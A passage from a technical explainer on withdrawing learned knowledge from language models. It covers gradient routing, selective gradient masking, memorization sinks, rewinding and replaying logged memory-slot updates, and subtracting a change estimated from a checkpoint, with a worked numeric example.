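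The shared adapter was not trained on the 20 users' facts, so resetting their slots leaves nothing about them in the adapter. Resetting slots would not remove what the adapter learned from the ten users whose data trained it. The adapter also raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.386 bits per byte, far more than the slots did, and resetting slots would not undo that increase.

#### Reserving part of a network during training

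Developers can apply the same principle while a network is learning most of what it knows. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, they label certain training data and reserve part of the network for it. Write $\theta_R$ for the reserved parameters and $\theta_S$ for the shared ones. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta\,g_R, \qquad \theta_S \leftarrow \theta_S - \eta\,m\,g_S,$$

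where $g_R$ and $g_S$ are the gradients and $m$ is 0 for labelled data and 1 for everything else. The labelled data therefore cannot change the shared parameters. After training, the developers zero the reserved part to remove what it learned.

Knowledge can still leak into the shared parameters through documents that should have been labelled but weren't. If a million documents contain unwanted material and 1% of them are unlabelled, the shared parameters can learn from those 10,000. The leak may be smaller than this suggests, because once the reserved part predicts the unwanted material well, the model also makes smaller errors on the unlabelled documents, which lead to smaller corrections to the shared parameters.

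Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In one experiment, they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then finetuned the model on biology. It took seven times as many steps to reach the level of an ordinary model as it did after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge by finetuning a finished model. The slow recovery suggests that much less biology was left in the network, though it doesn't directly measure how much had leaked.

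In a model with memory slots, a developer could reserve some slots for categories of material that may need to be removed. Zeroing these slots would be safer than zeroing ordinary ones, because they would hold no other pretrained knowledge. But the developer would have to choose the categories before training, and could remove only a whole category at once. For example, slots reserved for biology would not help the developer remove one false statement about an actress.

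Memorization sinks offer finer control. Whenever a document appears in training, it activates its own set of neurons alongside the neurons that all documents share. Developers can later switch off the document's own neurons. The shared neurons also learn from the document, so the separation depends on how much of the memorised text each group stores.

### Rewinding and replaying updates

When later updates depend on the one an operator wants to withdraw, the surest remedy is to restore the model to its state before that update, then repeat the later updates. With sparse memory finetuning, the operator can do this by logging the old values of the slots each update changes, instead of saving the whole table each time. For 1,000 updates of 500 slots each, the log needs only about one gigabyte.

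Suppose the 400th of 1,000 updates turns out to be false. The operator restores the values logged before update 1,000, then those logged before update 999, and so on back to update 400. The order matters because several updates may have changed the same slot. This returns the table to exactly how it was after update 399. The operator then trains the model again on the 600 later updates.

This would take little compute for updates like Lin and colleagues' trivia facts. Each batch has at most 64 sequences of 64 tokens, so 600 batches contain no more than 2.5 million tokens. Their document updates used sequences of up to 512 tokens, and repeating all 1,824 of them would take up to 60 million tokens. Both figures are tiny compared with pretraining, although a reset alone requires no training.

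Replay requires the operator to keep the training text, its order and the training settings. With an optimizer such as AdamW, the operator also needs the optimizer state saved just before the unwanted update. If the model wrote any of the training paraphrases after that update, the operator should generate them again, since they may repeat the false fact.

Careful ordering can reduce the work. Withdrawing a randomly chosen update out of 1,000 means repeating an average of about 500 later ones. If the operator applies the 100 least certain updates last, withdrawing one of those means repeating an average of about 50. Holding doubtful updates in a separate patch until someone has checked them would avoid most of the remaining work.

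Sometimes the operator has no log, or can no longer repeat the later training. *Model State Arithmetic* (2026) estimates the unwanted change from an earlier saved version of the model, called a checkpoint. The operator trains the checkpoint on the unwanted material alone and subtracts the resulting change from the current model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{current}} - \alpha\,(\theta'_c - \theta_c).$$

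Here $\theta_c$ is the checkpoint's parameter vector, $\theta'_c$ is that vector after training on the unwanted material, and $\alpha$ controls how much to subtract. The calculation can cover the readout and backbone as well as the slots, so it can address changes that a slot reset would leave in place.

The result is only an estimate, as the earlier example with one slot and a learning rate of 0.5 shows. Update A moves the slot towards 1, update B moves it towards 2, and the operator wants to remove A. In the checkpoint saved before both updates, the slot is at 0, and training the checkpoint on A raises it to 0.5. Training on B alone would raise the slot from 0 to 1.0.

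| Order of updates | Current value | After subtracting 0.5 | Correct value | Correct $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B, then A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The right amount to subtract depends on the order of the updates. In the second case, a checkpoint saved between B and A would have given the correct answer, because training it on A would have changed nothing. An operator who cannot keep a full log should therefore at least save a checkpoint just before any update they might have to withdraw.
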